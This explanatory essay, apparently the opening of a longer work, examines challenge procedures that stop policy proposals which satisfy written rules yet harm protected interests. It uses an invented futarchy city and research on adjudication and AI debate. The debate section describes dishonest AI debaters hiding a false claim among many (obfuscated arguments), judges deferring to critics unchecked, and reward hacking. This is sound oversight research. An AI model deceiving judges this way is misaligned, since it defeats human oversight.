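# Challenge procedures for policy proposals that obey the rules but harm protected interests

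## Proposals that pass every rule and still do harm

A challenge procedure is a stage in policymaking at which independent parties try to show, before a proposal takes effect, that it would cause harm the rules don't forbid. Institutions need one when they choose policies by a single measured goal. Such an institution usually knows that its measure leaves things out, so it adds a constraint list, a set of written rules that every proposal must satisfy however well it scores on the measure. Each rule guards a protected interest, such as tenants' access to housing aid. But the proposer, the party that submits a policy and gains if the institution adopts it, can study the rules for harms their wording allows. A constraint-evading proposal satisfies every rule on the list but still harms an interest the list was meant to protect.

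Ordinary legislatures also have trouble with loopholes, but the problem is clearest in futarchy, a form of government that adopts the policies betting markets predict will raise an officially measured goal. This is because the measured goal and the list determine nearly every decision in a futarchy.

### How a futarchy chooses

The economist Robin Hanson proposed this idea in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000). Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, the welfare metric, and oversee its measurement after the fact, while speculators judge which policies would raise it. Hanson starts from GDP and imagines adding lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness. Anyone who pays a fee may submit a policy, and it becomes law if market estimates of welfare are clearly higher with the policy than without it.

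The estimate comes from a decision market. Suppose a city scores itself by median household income, the income of the middle household when all are ranked from poorest to richest. An exchange sells an asset that will pay one dollar for every $100,000 of median income on some later date, so a median of $60,000 pays 60 cents. The exchange opens two markets in this asset, one for if the city adopts the proposal and one for if the city rejects it. Once the city decides, the exchange cancels all trades in the market whose condition failed and refunds the traders. Traders in the adoption market can therefore ignore what would happen if the city rejects the proposal, and the price there roughly reflects the median they expect if the city adopts it. If the price is 61.5 cents in the adoption market and 60 cents in the rejection market, traders expect the median to be $1,500 higher if the city adopts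 the proposal than if it rejects it.

In Hanson's notation, W is the metric, N is the new policy and Q is the status quo. The city adopts N when E[W|N], the expected value of W given N, is clearly greater than E[W|Q]. Under one of Hanson's illustrative rules, "clearly" means a price difference of at least twice the bid-ask spread (the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers want) in each of two consecutive weeks.

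Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy* calls this an "as yet untried form of government", and no nation has tried it since. Some blockchain organizations, which hold shared funds and make decisions through software, now use decision markets. In *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, the crypto investment firm Galaxy counted $50.5 million controlled by these markets across 22 organizations in October 2026. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of parties might decide a market's design and the values built into it, even where members approve the arrangement in a routine vote. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) argues that such systems need human reviewers, whose power members then have to trust.

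Another serious objection to futarchy, made in *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, is that traders must price welfare given that a policy passes, which can differ from the welfare that the policy causes. This is a separate problem, because a proposal that evades the constraints does harm even when the prices are exactly right.

### An invented city

This case and its figures are invented. A city adopts any policy that its decision market predicts will raise median household income. The only constraints on housing aid are that no policy may cut the rate of aid or remove any group's eligibility. A developer proposes that claimants renew their aid in person, every month, at one office. This satisfies both constraints, because the rate stays the same and every group stays eligible. But tenants who work shifts, care for small children, or live two bus rides away miss a renewal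 and lose the aid. They fall behind on the rent and leave the city, which raises the median. The developer gains $20 million, and the tenants lose $30 million in total.

The median income can rise without anyone earning more. If five households on a street earn $20,000, $30,000, $50,000, $70,000 and $90,000, the median is $50,000. If the two poorest households move away, the median rises to $70,000, even though the remaining three earn the same as before.

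The speculators have done their job, since they make money by forecasting the median. A speculator who works out that the tenants will leave buys the asset in the adoption market and pushes its price up, so better foresight makes adoption more likely. The tenants could also bet that the median will fall, but they would lose.

Part of the problem here is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Issues with futarchy* (Lizka V, 2021), written during an internship at the research organization Rethink Priorities, gives a deliberate caricature in which GDP weighs heavily in the metric, so a law that makes people spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills would pass. The city could fix this part of the problem by following the same households wherever they move, so that their departure no longer inflated the figure. But the constraint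 list would be as easy to evade as before. A proposer with a policy that really did raise incomes could still fund it by making aid so tiresome to claim that fewer tenants collected it, and the two rules on housing aid would not prevent this.

### What Hanson offers for rights, and where it stops

Hanson considers the objection that futarchy does not guarantee basic rights, and suggests two remedies. The government could collect statistics on rights violations and give them a large negative weight in the welfare metric, so that speculators would expect lower welfare from any policy likely to cause them. Or the constitution could empower courts to reject policies that violate certain stated rights. His final design includes this court review. Only "valid" policies can become law, and a valid policy may not violate a constitutional guarantee such as a bill of rights, or substantially and systematically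 influence how the state defines or measures welfare.

In the invented city, both safeguards can miss a harm that nobody has named. The statisticians must define a violation before they can weigh any, and if they take the definition from the constraint list, they will count rate cuts and removals of eligibility but not monthly renewal. A judge who checks the proposal against the same list will find no breach. If someone had thought to count the eligible tenants who stop receiving aid, the proposal would have scored lower in the market, and if someone had written in a right to renew by post, the court would have struck the proposal out. Both safeguards can work well once someone has named the harm, but the proposer is free to look for one that nobody has named.

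Hanson's partial answer is to put more into the metric. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects whatever the tests miss, so a flat salary can be better. But according to Hanson, speculators are nearly indifferent to risk and exert no hidden effort that a noisy measure could misdirect. He therefore sees no reason to leave out any factor that contributes substantially to welfare, even if the state can measure it only roughly. This deals with interests that are hard to measure, but does little for those nobody thought of when the representatives drew up the metric.

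Lengthening the list may backfire. In 1788 James Iredell, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, told North Carolina's ratifying convention that a bill of rights would be dangerous because it would imply that the government could impair every right the bill left out. Chung and Fortnow turned his argument into a formal model in *Loopholes* (2014). A legislator writes a law, and a judge applies it much later. There are either one or two bad actions, with even odds, among a very large number of harmless ones, and the legislator has time to think of only one or two actions of any kind. If the law does not mention an action that comes before the judge, the judge can allow it at once or spend effort *e* on a fairness test that gives the right answer with probability *p*. A wrong ruling carries a loss of 1.

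Suppose a legislator has thought of only one action, a bad one, and believes the judge will allow anything not on the list. If he lists it, the expected loss is about 1/8, because there is a one-half chance that a second bad action exists, and that action comes before the judge in a quarter of cases. If he lists nothing, the judge has no guidance and tests everything, at an expected loss of 1 − *p*. He does better with no list whenever 1 − *p* is below 1/8, meaning the judge's test is right more than seven times in eight. The legislator's belief is consistent with the judge's incentives. A list that includes a bad action suggests that the legislator thought of a lot, and on the most favorable reading of his awareness, the chance that an unlisted action is bad is only 7/48. The judge skips the test if its expected loss, including both errors and effort (1 − *p* + *e*), is greater than 7/48.

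In the model, adding a sentence that says the list is not exhaustive doesn't help either. A legislator who has thought of little can write that sentence as easily as one who has thought of much, so the judge learns nothing from it. This result is theoretical, with very few actions and no data. It shows that Iredell's fear was coherent, but not that courts behave this way. Still, it gives the city a reason to hesitate before answering the monthly renewal with a third rule, then a fourth.

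Judges sometimes look past the wording of a law. Chung and Fortnow discuss an 1892 case in which a New York church had hired a pastor from England. A federal statute forbade bringing in foreigners under contract to perform labor "of any kind", with exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, among others, but not for pastors. The Supreme Court sided with the church. Chung and Fortnow consider the possibility that the Court abused its power, but also offer a benign reading, in which the justices asked whether the drafters had thought of pastors and decided that they had not. A court could ask the same about monthly renewal. But the Court excused a church that had broken the letter of the law, and the tenants would need a court to condemn a proposer who had followed it. They would also need someone to raise the matter in time, with evidence.

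### The parts of a challenge procedure

A challenger is a party that argues, for a reward or by appointment, that a proposal harms a protected interest. Anyone designing a procedure around a challenger has five decisions to make, and the invented city could make them in quite different ways.

- Who may challenge. The city could open the door to everybody, including a law student with no stake in housing or a rival developer with a large one. It could also admit only tenants, or only a person it has appointed.
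- What the challenger must show. Proof that the proposal breaks a listed rule cannot be the standard, since the proposal breaks none. The challenger has to show harm to the interest behind the rule, here that eligible tenants would lose aid because of the monthly visit.
- Who decides. The adjudicator may be one official, a panel, a court or a vote.
- Who pays. The city might fund a bounty, a payment to a challenger whose challenge the adjudicator upholds. It might also require a bond from either side, money that the party deposits and forfeits if the ruling goes against it.
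- What follows. The adjudicator could reject the proposal outright, or send it back for amendment, perhaps with yearly renewal by post. The city could also add a constraint, for instance that no policy may lower the share of eligible tenants who receive aid. A new constraint catches the next proposal of the same kind, and it gives the next proposer a new form of words to study.

Several existing institutions resemble a challenge. A veto can also stop a proposal, but its holder need not show anything. An auditor compares conduct or accounts with an existing standard, so an auditor of the renewal office would correctly report that the rate and the eligibility rules had not changed. Public comment lets people object at the right time, before adoption, but the body that collects the comments need not rule on each objection and pays no one for finding a good one. A lawsuit after the harm produces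 a ruling, but by then the tenants have moved away, and they would ordinarily have to point to a law that somebody broke.

The closest thing to a challenge procedure in Hanson's own design is a second market that can veto proposals. He worries about "bugs" in the welfare metric, which are unintended consequences of how the representatives simplified some value, and he doubts that they could always fix the metric before a bad policy did lasting damage. So he adds a market in welfare as the representatives will define it after a delay, say a year. A proposal fails if this market clearly estimates that adopting it would lower welfare under the later definition. In the invented city, a trader who noticed the displaced tenants could bet that the council would soon count them. Unlike the negative weight and the courts, this market covers harms that nobody has yet written down.

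It has weaknesses as a substitute, however. The traders are forecasting what politicians will do, so the price leaves out any harm that the council would go on ignoring. If the city adopts the proposal, some of the tenants with the best reason to demand a correction will have left before the year ends. The incentive is also wrong, because trades in the veto market stand only if the city adopts the policy, and so they pay only when the warning fails. A trader whose selling brings about the veto gets the stake back and earns nothing from those trades. A bounty would pay the person whose warning succeeds.

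Lizka V lists the lack of sanity checks as one of futarchy's problems and suggests letting courts rule on attempts to manipulate the measurement of welfare, but expects this to be very hard. Challenge procedures are a broader attempt at the same kind of check and take three main forms. With bounties, the institution pays whoever demonstrates a hidden harm. The economist Martin Shubik suggested a similar scheme for legislation in *The “Unintended Consequences” Game* (2009), with a $1 million first prize for finding a bill's most egregious loophole. In a challenge market, people stake or trade money on whether a proposal will be found harmful. A devil's advocate is a person the institution appoints to argue against a proposal, whatever their own opinion.

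Whether any of these would protect the tenants depends on three things. The first is scale. The city may receive far more proposals than challengers can study or adjudicators can hear, so a harm that takes weeks to document could be missed in a busy month. The second is collusion. The developer stands to gain $20 million, and could offer a challenger more than the bounty to stay silent or to bring a weak case and lose it. The third is whether people would game the procedure instead of the rules. A proposer who once studied the constraint list can study the adjudicator's habits, and challengers who live on bounties have an incentive to find harm in sound proposals. No futarchy is known to have run a full procedure of this kind, so most of the evidence comes from fields where people already earn money or hold office by finding fault: software security, patents, the courts, blockchains and,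 for some centuries, the Catholic Church. Experiments on group decisions provide further evidence.

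## What a challenger must show, and how a less informed judge can decide

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can usually prove it by making it happen again. The researcher sends the maintainers an input, and when they run it, the program crashes or leaks a password. Nobody has to agree on what the program is for. A challenger in the invented city can't offer this kind of proof, because the tenants haven't lost their aid yet and no rule defines the loss as a wrong.

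A challenge succeeds when the adjudicator accepts both a judgment about purpose and a forecast. The judgment is that the city's bans on cutting the rate of aid and on removing any group's eligibility are meant to keep poor tenants housed. The forecast is that fewer eligible tenants would receive aid if they had to renew in person every month than under the present arrangement.

The developer can contest either one. He might concede that some tenants will miss appointments, but argue that the council always expected claimants to accept some inconvenience, since meeting them in person prevents fraud. Or he might accept the purpose and dispute the forecast. The city could narrow the argument about purpose by writing a reason beside each constraint when it adopts the list, such as "so that eligible tenants can pay their rent". The adjudicator would still have to interpret the reason, but would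 not have to guess what the drafters intended, as the Supreme Court had to in the case of the New York church. Written reasons won't make the forecast certain, so the city also has to decide how sure the adjudicator must be.

### How much proof to ask for

Suppose that 10,000 tenants receive housing aid (all figures in this example are invented). Under the lowest standard, a challenger would only have to give a plausible mechanism, meaning a believable account of how the proposal would harm someone. A challenger could write one in an afternoon. For example, many of the tenants might struggle to renew their aid because the renewal office is open only from nine to five, when they are working at a warehouse. But someone could give such an account for almost any proposal. Putting the renewal form online would hurt tenants without internet access, and a new tram line could raise rents near the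 stops. A city that rejected proposals on this standard would adopt very little, but it could still use the standard to decide which challenges deserve a hearing.

A stricter rule would require the challenger to show that harm is probable. In the trial model of *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026), the arbitrator applies this rule and finds for the plaintiff only if the plaintiff's version is strictly more likely than not. For the city, however, this rule doesn't set how large the harm must be. Under almost any change to the scheme, at least one tenant in 10,000 will probably miss a renewal, so the challenger would win nearly every time. If the city instead interprets "harm" as mass displacement, it will adopt a proposal with a 30% chance of cutting off 5,000 tenants, even though the expected number of tenants losing aid is 1,500.

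A threshold deals with both cases. The city could reject any proposal expected to cut off more than 200 eligible tenants. It would then allow a plan that is certain to cut off 50 tenants and reject one with a 30% chance of cutting off 5,000, because the expected number is 1,500. Somebody would have to estimate the number from a survey, a trial at one office or the records of a town that has tried monthly renewal. This may take weeks and cost more than a small bounty. The city would also need to add up related proposals, or a developer could bring four plans that each cut off 150 people.

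The right degree of certainty depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *L* the loss from adopting a harmful proposal, and *G* the loss from rejecting a harmless one. Rejection is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). This threshold is "more likely than not" only when the two losses are equal. In the city's case, *G* is the developer's $20 million gain. If the city counts the tenants' whole $30 million loss as *L*, it should reject the plan at any probability above 40%. If it subtracts the developer's gain from the tenants' loss, *L* is only $10 million and the threshold rises to 67%. The 40% threshold fits the idea of a constraint better, since a constraint should hold however much a proposal gains elsewhere.

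### Why the choice of cases matters more than the judge

If nearly all challenges are unsound, most of the challenges that even a good adjudicator upholds will be unsound. Suppose that 5% of proposals evade the constraints, and that the adjudicator upholds 80% of sound challenges and 10% of unsound ones. If challengers contest every one of 1,000 proposals, 50 challenges are sound, and the adjudicator upholds 40 of them. The other 950 are unsound, and the adjudicator upholds 95 of them. About 30% of the upheld challenges (40 of 135) are therefore sound, and the city blocks more than two harmless proposals for each harmful one.

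Now suppose challengers select their cases, so that half of their challenges are sound. Out of 100 challenges, the adjudicator upholds 40 sound ones and 5 unsound ones, so about 89% of upheld challenges are sound. If challengers contested everything, the adjudicator could reach 89% only by upholding just 5 of the 950 unsound challenges, an error rate of about 0.5% instead of 10%. It is probably easier to find challengers who choose well than an adjudicator that accurate.

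A bond can encourage that choice. Someone who challenges everything wins 13.5% of the time on these figures. With a bounty of $100,000 and no bond, they make an average of $13,500 per challenge, so it pays to file as many as possible if filing is cheap. If they forfeit a $20,000 bond after each loss, they instead lose an average of $3,800 per challenge. A challenger whose cases are sound half the time wins 45% of them and still makes an average of $34,000 per challenge, before research costs.

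However, the share of upheld challenges that are sound does not account for harmful proposals that nobody challenged. If challengers notice only 20 of the 50 evasive proposals and also bring 20 unsound challenges, the adjudicator upholds 16 sound challenges and 2 unsound ones. The share is again 89%, but 34 of the 50 harmful proposals take effect.

### Whether judging is easier than finding

Paying outsiders to search makes sense if an adjudicator can recognize a harm that he or she would not have found alone. Part of the housing case meets this condition. The challenger has to imagine all the ways a change of procedure could hurt somebody, while the adjudicator only has to compare the office's opening hours with the warehouse's shifts. But estimating how many tenants would miss a renewal and deciding what the council meant to protect are as hard for the adjudicator as for the challenger.

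In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI models programming problems and visual logic puzzles, which have definite answers. Models that solved 60–74% of the tasks themselves were right 76–91% of the time when they judged whether a proposed solution was correct. Part of this gap arises because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, while a guess at a program is almost never right. The gap did not predict whether a critic would help a judge, and some judges got no help from one even though the models were much better at checking than at solving.

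An adjudicator may need more than an accusation, and economists have studied what else could help a judge who knows less than the parties.

### Learning from people with something to gain

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their setting, a party can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose the developer has a study of how many tenants would miss a renewal and tells the adjudicator only that the figure is "no more than 40%". A sophisticated adjudicator assumes it is 40%, since a developer with a lower figure would have shown it. The developer therefore does best by handing over the study, and the adjudicator needs no challenger.

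This skepticism requires the adjudicator to know what the developer wants and that such a study is likely to exist. An unsophisticated adjudicator learns only what somebody chooses to reveal. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties is not generally enough for that adjudicator, but it can make up for the missing knowledge and skepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* gives the conditions for a naive judge: the parties know the same things, both hold verifiable evidence of the truth, and one of them prefers the decision that the judge would reach with full information.

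The tenants do prefer that decision, but they don't have the developer's study, and a forecast is easier to slant than a document. Vaccari (2023) studies two equally informed advisers with opposed interests and points out that the optimistic result depends on misreporting being prohibitively difficult. When lying is feasible, the decision maker may, intuitively, hear conflicting advice and choose badly.

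Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested people in roughly this position. Their 324 subjects, acting as jurors, answered two-choice math questions from a college entrance test, gaining 50 cents for each right answer and losing 50 cents for each wrong one. For each question, two other subjects saw the correct answer and acted as experts. One expert earned money when the jurors were right, and the other when they were wrong. Both could lie. The jurors knew that the experts were adversaries, but not which one earned money from wrong answers.

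Competition alone generally did not make jurors more accurate than people working unaided, though it helped when both experts told the truth. Fines for lying worked much better. A $15 fine raised the chance that experts told the truth by 44% and the chance that jurors answered correctly by 56%. Fines of $5 and $1 made experts about as truthful, even though a successful lie could earn the hostile expert $5.50. The threat of a check by the experimenters made experts more truthful only if experts caught lying also lost money.

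In another version, the experts exchanged reasons in writing and the jurors read the transcript. The hostile expert now always lied and the friendly expert never did, so their advice always conflicted. The jurors still did better than people working alone, which suggests that they could tell good reasons from bad ones. This is encouraging for a challenge procedure, in which one side will usually have a motive to mislead. But the experimenters knew every answer and could fine a liar at once. The city could fine a developer for suppressing a study, but it could hardly do so for an optimistic forecast, because it won't know for months how many tenants miss their renewals.

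### Why one investigator is not enough

The city might avoid the quarrel by hiring one neutral investigator to look for evidence on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason this could fail even if the investigator is honest. The city can't observe how hard the investigator searches, and it is harder to base a contract on the evidence found than on the decision made. The city therefore has to tie pay to the decision, so an investigator who has already made one discovery gains nothing from a second.

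*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model, which has three possible decisions: a move in one direction, a move in the other, and the status quo. In the city, these could be requiring monthly renewal in person, making renewal easier than it is today, and changing nothing. Good evidence may exist for one move, both or neither. The city makes a move if it has evidence for that move only, and otherwise keeps the status quo.

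Suppose each search costs the investigator $10,000 in effort and finds evidence with probability 0.3. The city pays *w* if it moves from the status quo in either direction. It pays nothing if it keeps the status quo, since that would reward an investigator who never looked. An investigator who searches one side expects to earn 0.3*w* − $10,000. One who searches both sides is paid only if exactly one search succeeds. This happens with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the expected earnings are 0.42*w* − $20,000. The second search adds only 0.12*w* to expected pay because it often cancels the first finding. To make it worth $10,000 of effort, *w* must be at least $83,333. At that minimum, the city pays an average of $35,000 for $20,000 of work.

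If a search succeeds with probability *x*, the second search adds *x*(1 − 2*x*)*w* to the searcher's expected payment. This falls to zero at *x* = 0.5, where one person will not search both sides for any payment of this kind.

Two advocates, each searching one side, don't have this problem. The city pays one only if it adopts monthly renewal and the other only if it makes renewal easier. Each wins when their search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so a prize of $47,619 is enough. The city's average bill falls to $20,000, which equals the cost of the work.

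Beniers and colleagues then consider searches that take time. If both advocates search at once and one finds evidence early, the other may give up, because the best outcome it can still achieve is the status quo, for which the contract pays nothing. The city can fix this by paying for the status quo as well, but then it sometimes rewards people who did nothing. A cheaper solution is to let one advocate go first and set the other's reward afterwards. This resembles a challenge procedure, in which the proposal and the case for it come before the challenge. Once the developer has shown that personal visits catch fraud, the city can offer a challenger $33,333 for evidence that restores the status quo. At a 0.3 chance of success, this just covers the $10,000 search. This approach costs the city less money, but it leads to a slower decision or less searching.

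Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can forge or conceal evidence and that the decision maker responds to it correctly. Their model is therefore about who should search for evidence, and it doesn't help an adjudicator who can't understand what the searchers find. Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, reaches a related conclusion, that interested parties must gather the information when adjudicators have wide discretion. This is relevant here because anyone who rules on the purpose of a constraint has a good deal of discretion.

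It also matters how strongly the searcher disagrees. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2008) models a decision maker choosing among advisers who share the decision maker's goals but hold different beliefs about the facts. An adviser who disagrees more works harder to find evidence but hides more of it. Even so, the decision maker does best with an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat. *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón, 2022) finds that an expert who favors a proposal can make its approval less likely, because the proposer has less reason to improve it. This happens when proposers respond easily to incentives and the status quo isn't too attractive.

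### Party-led and judge-led inquiries

In an adversarial system, such as an American or English court, the parties gather and present the evidence, and the judge largely listens. In an inquisitorial system, common in continental Europe, the judge takes an active part in producing the evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares the two as ways of estimating a quantity. In the paper, the adversarial court works from the difference between the most favorable evidence on each side, and the inquisitorial court takes an average of the evidence. The parties know more than the judge, but the judge is neutral, and neither system is better in every case.

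*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment, dating from 2000, that compared two procedures. In one, a referee stayed silent while two opposed parties developed and presented the facts. In the other, the referee ran the inquiry and treated the parties as witnesses. In each dispute, the party who deserved to lose held discrediting information. When only that party knew about it, the referee-led procedure uncovered more hidden facts and produced more accurate decisions. When the party who deserved to win had a clue about it, the party-led procedure did better on both counts.

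If the developer privately knows that a fifth of claimants missed their visits in another town, an outside challenger wouldn't know what to ask for, and an official who can demand documents is more likely to find out. But if the tenants' association has heard rumors from that town, a challenger can seek the records. A bounty procedure therefore works best against harms that have left some trace outside the proposer's files. The city could cover more cases by letting the adjudicator demand documents, or by requiring every proposer to disclose the studies behind a proposal.

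Sometimes neither procedure brings out the decisive fact. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that adversarial decision makers were more inclined to divide the disputed amount equally in those cases. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) reports that later work on the same data also found inquisitorial decisions more accurate when the facts stayed hidden. A tendency to split the difference would benefit a developer who asks for weekly visits in the hope of getting monthly ones.

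Guerra and colleagues describe a 1972 experiment by Thibaut and others in which some subjects heard the facts of a case from one person and others heard them from two. Subjects' initial bias affected their decisions less when they heard two presenters. That would matter for an adjudicator who has already read the developer's promotional material.

Guerra and colleagues' own experiment was about cost. They treated a trial as a contest in which the side that spends more wins, but gave a head start to the side with the better case. A larger head start represents a more active, or inquisitorial, judge. If damages are 100 and the head start is 20, the two sides should in theory spend 80 between them, and with a head start of 80 they should spend 20. In the laboratory, people did spend less under the more inquisitorial rules. They also took somewhat more care to avoid causing harm, though the difference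 wasn't always statistically significant, and they settled fewer disputes out of court. Fewer settlements may be an advantage in the city. A settlement normally compensates the person harmed, but a private deal between a developer and a bounty hunter would leave the tenants with nothing.

If the parties do run the inquiry, challengers should have the right to reply after their evidence is cross-examined. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, one party presents evidence and the other may cross-examine to suggest that the presenter held something back. The cross-examiner asks questions that raise doubt and avoids the one whose answer might settle it. When the presenter has no right of reply, cross-examination doesn't reduce errors for a given body of evidence. It only replaces some mistakes in the presenter's favor with mistakes against the presenter. It also makes evidence less likely to win, which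 discourages people from gathering it and makes rulings worse overall. A right of reply reduces errors for a given body of evidence, though some of the discouragement remains. In the city's case, a developer's lawyers could make honest challengers give up unless the procedure lets those challengers respond.

### Debate between AI systems

Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem because they expect to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. The debaters would keep narrowing their disagreement until they reached something the judge could check, so the judge would not have to examine the whole question.

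*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. The reviewing AI claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coding AI traces the calculation step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, which uses a library function. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version number without reading the rest of the code. In the city, a dispute about displaced tenants could narrow in the same way to whether the staffing plan provides for evening appointments.

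The 2018 work included a mathematical proof that a judge with limited computing power can, by watching a debate, correctly decide problems far too complex to solve alone. But the proof assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find a flaw if there is one.

A dishonest debater can exploit an opponent's limited abilities by breaking an easy question into many hard claims, at least one of them false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which claim is false. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged without prompting in experiments reported in 2020.

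The developer might submit a model with 200 assumptions about travel times, shift patterns and reminder letters, and conclude from it that only 1% of tenants will miss a renewal. The challenger knows that 20% missed theirs in a similar town, so something in the model must be wrong. If the rules require the challenger to name the faulty assumption, and nothing makes it stand out, a guess has a 1 in 200 chance of being right. The adjudicator then rules for the developer because the challenger couldn't find the error.

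One reply is to make the debaters write out the full argument in a form people can judge. This protects an honest debater of limited ability, but it gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read everything.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change who has to find the flaw. A prover breaks the question into claims, and an estimator assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then dispute one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can locate the error, the prover can't show that any probability is unreasonable, and the estimator wins. The estimator needs only somewhat more computation than the prover. In the city example, the challenger could assign probabilities to the developer's 200 assumptions, and the developer would have to show which ones were wrong.

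This creates the opposite danger, that an estimator can defeat a true argument by slightly lowering the probabilities of many of its claims. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely. If each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore holds only for stable arguments, meaning those where small changes in the claims' probabilities don't much change the probability of the conclusion. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by defining stability through conditional probabilities instead of each claim's overall probability.

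Stability affects only whether the procedure accepts good arguments. An honest estimator still wins on average against a dishonest prover when the argument is unstable, but the procedure rejects some true conclusions for which no stable argument is available. A city that cares more about its constraints than about speed might accept this, because an adjudicator would turn down a forecast that only works if dozens of guesses are all nearly perfect. However, the proof covers average results over many questions. It also relies on human judgment to settle the small claims at the end, so splitting up the argument won't resolve a disagreement about what a constraint is for.

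### What happens with real judges

The theorems don't show whether actual judges benefit. Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, with a stronger model proposing the answers. The proposer argued for its answer either on its own or with a critic who was free to agree or disagree. The researchers scored the judges on how well they recognized both right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

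A critic improved the scores in three of the five pairs of models. The gains were 14 and 15.7 points on the logic puzzles and 14 points on the programming problems, though a simpler prompt cut the last figure to 7.3. In the other two pairs the critic made no difference. Where critics helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This kind of improvement is valuable for a challenge procedure because it means blocking more harmful proposals without blocking many more harmless ones.

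In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairs that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarized the critic's objection and took it as evidence without checking it. One of these judges checked answers for itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts examined when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one. With only five pairs, this is still a hypothesis, and because the failed pairs lacked both conditions, the experiment can't show which matters more. The results do suggest an easy precaution for the city, which is to require adjudicators to record how they checked the challenger's main claim.

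A single independent objection produced almost all of the benefit, and rebuttals added little. On programming problems, a second advocate for the proposal could not substitute for a critic. The small effect of rebuttals seems to conflict with Fluet and Lanzi's case for a right of reply, but the strength of the judge may explain the difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment that used AI judges to train other models. A deliberately weakened judge did best when it saw an answer, a criticism and a rebuttal, next best without the rebuttal, and worst with the answer alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage. So a reply is probably worth the time when the adjudicator can't check the objection without help.

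*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, with human judges. The 507 participants had to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and about half started with a mistaken view of the general subject. In the main experiment, each person read one debate between two copies of an AI model, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

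The comparison supports hearing two sides, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. An adjudicator with that accuracy on both sound and unsound challenges would uphold about 58% of the sound ones and 42% of the unsound ones, far from the 80% and 10% assumed earlier. If challengers chose their cases well enough that half were sound, about 58% of upheld challenges would be sound. If they contested everything, the figure would be under 7%. A city adjudicator might do better, with more than a few minutes to decide and the power to call witnesses. But every question in the experiment had a known answer, and disputes without one may be harder to judge.

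Requiring more certainty makes judgments more accurate but leaves fewer to act on. In Carro and colleagues' data from people who had read debates, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments reached that level of confidence. A city that upheld challenges only when the adjudicator was this confident would uphold fewer by mistake, but it would also let many harmful proposals through unless it delayed proposals when the adjudicator was in doubt.

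Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Replacing a human adjudicator with a small model could therefore make rulings worse, and a city would need to test newer models before relying on them.

The best human results came from combining several people's judgments. When Carro and colleagues grouped individual answers into panels and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy further. When three identical AI judges conferred, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern. A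 city with several adjudicators should probably choose people with different backgrounds and collect their votes before they confer.

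## Bounties for showing hidden harm

An adjudicator can rule only on harms that somebody brings forward, and finding them takes skilled work. A bounty is the most direct way for an institution to get people to do that work.

### Shubik's contest

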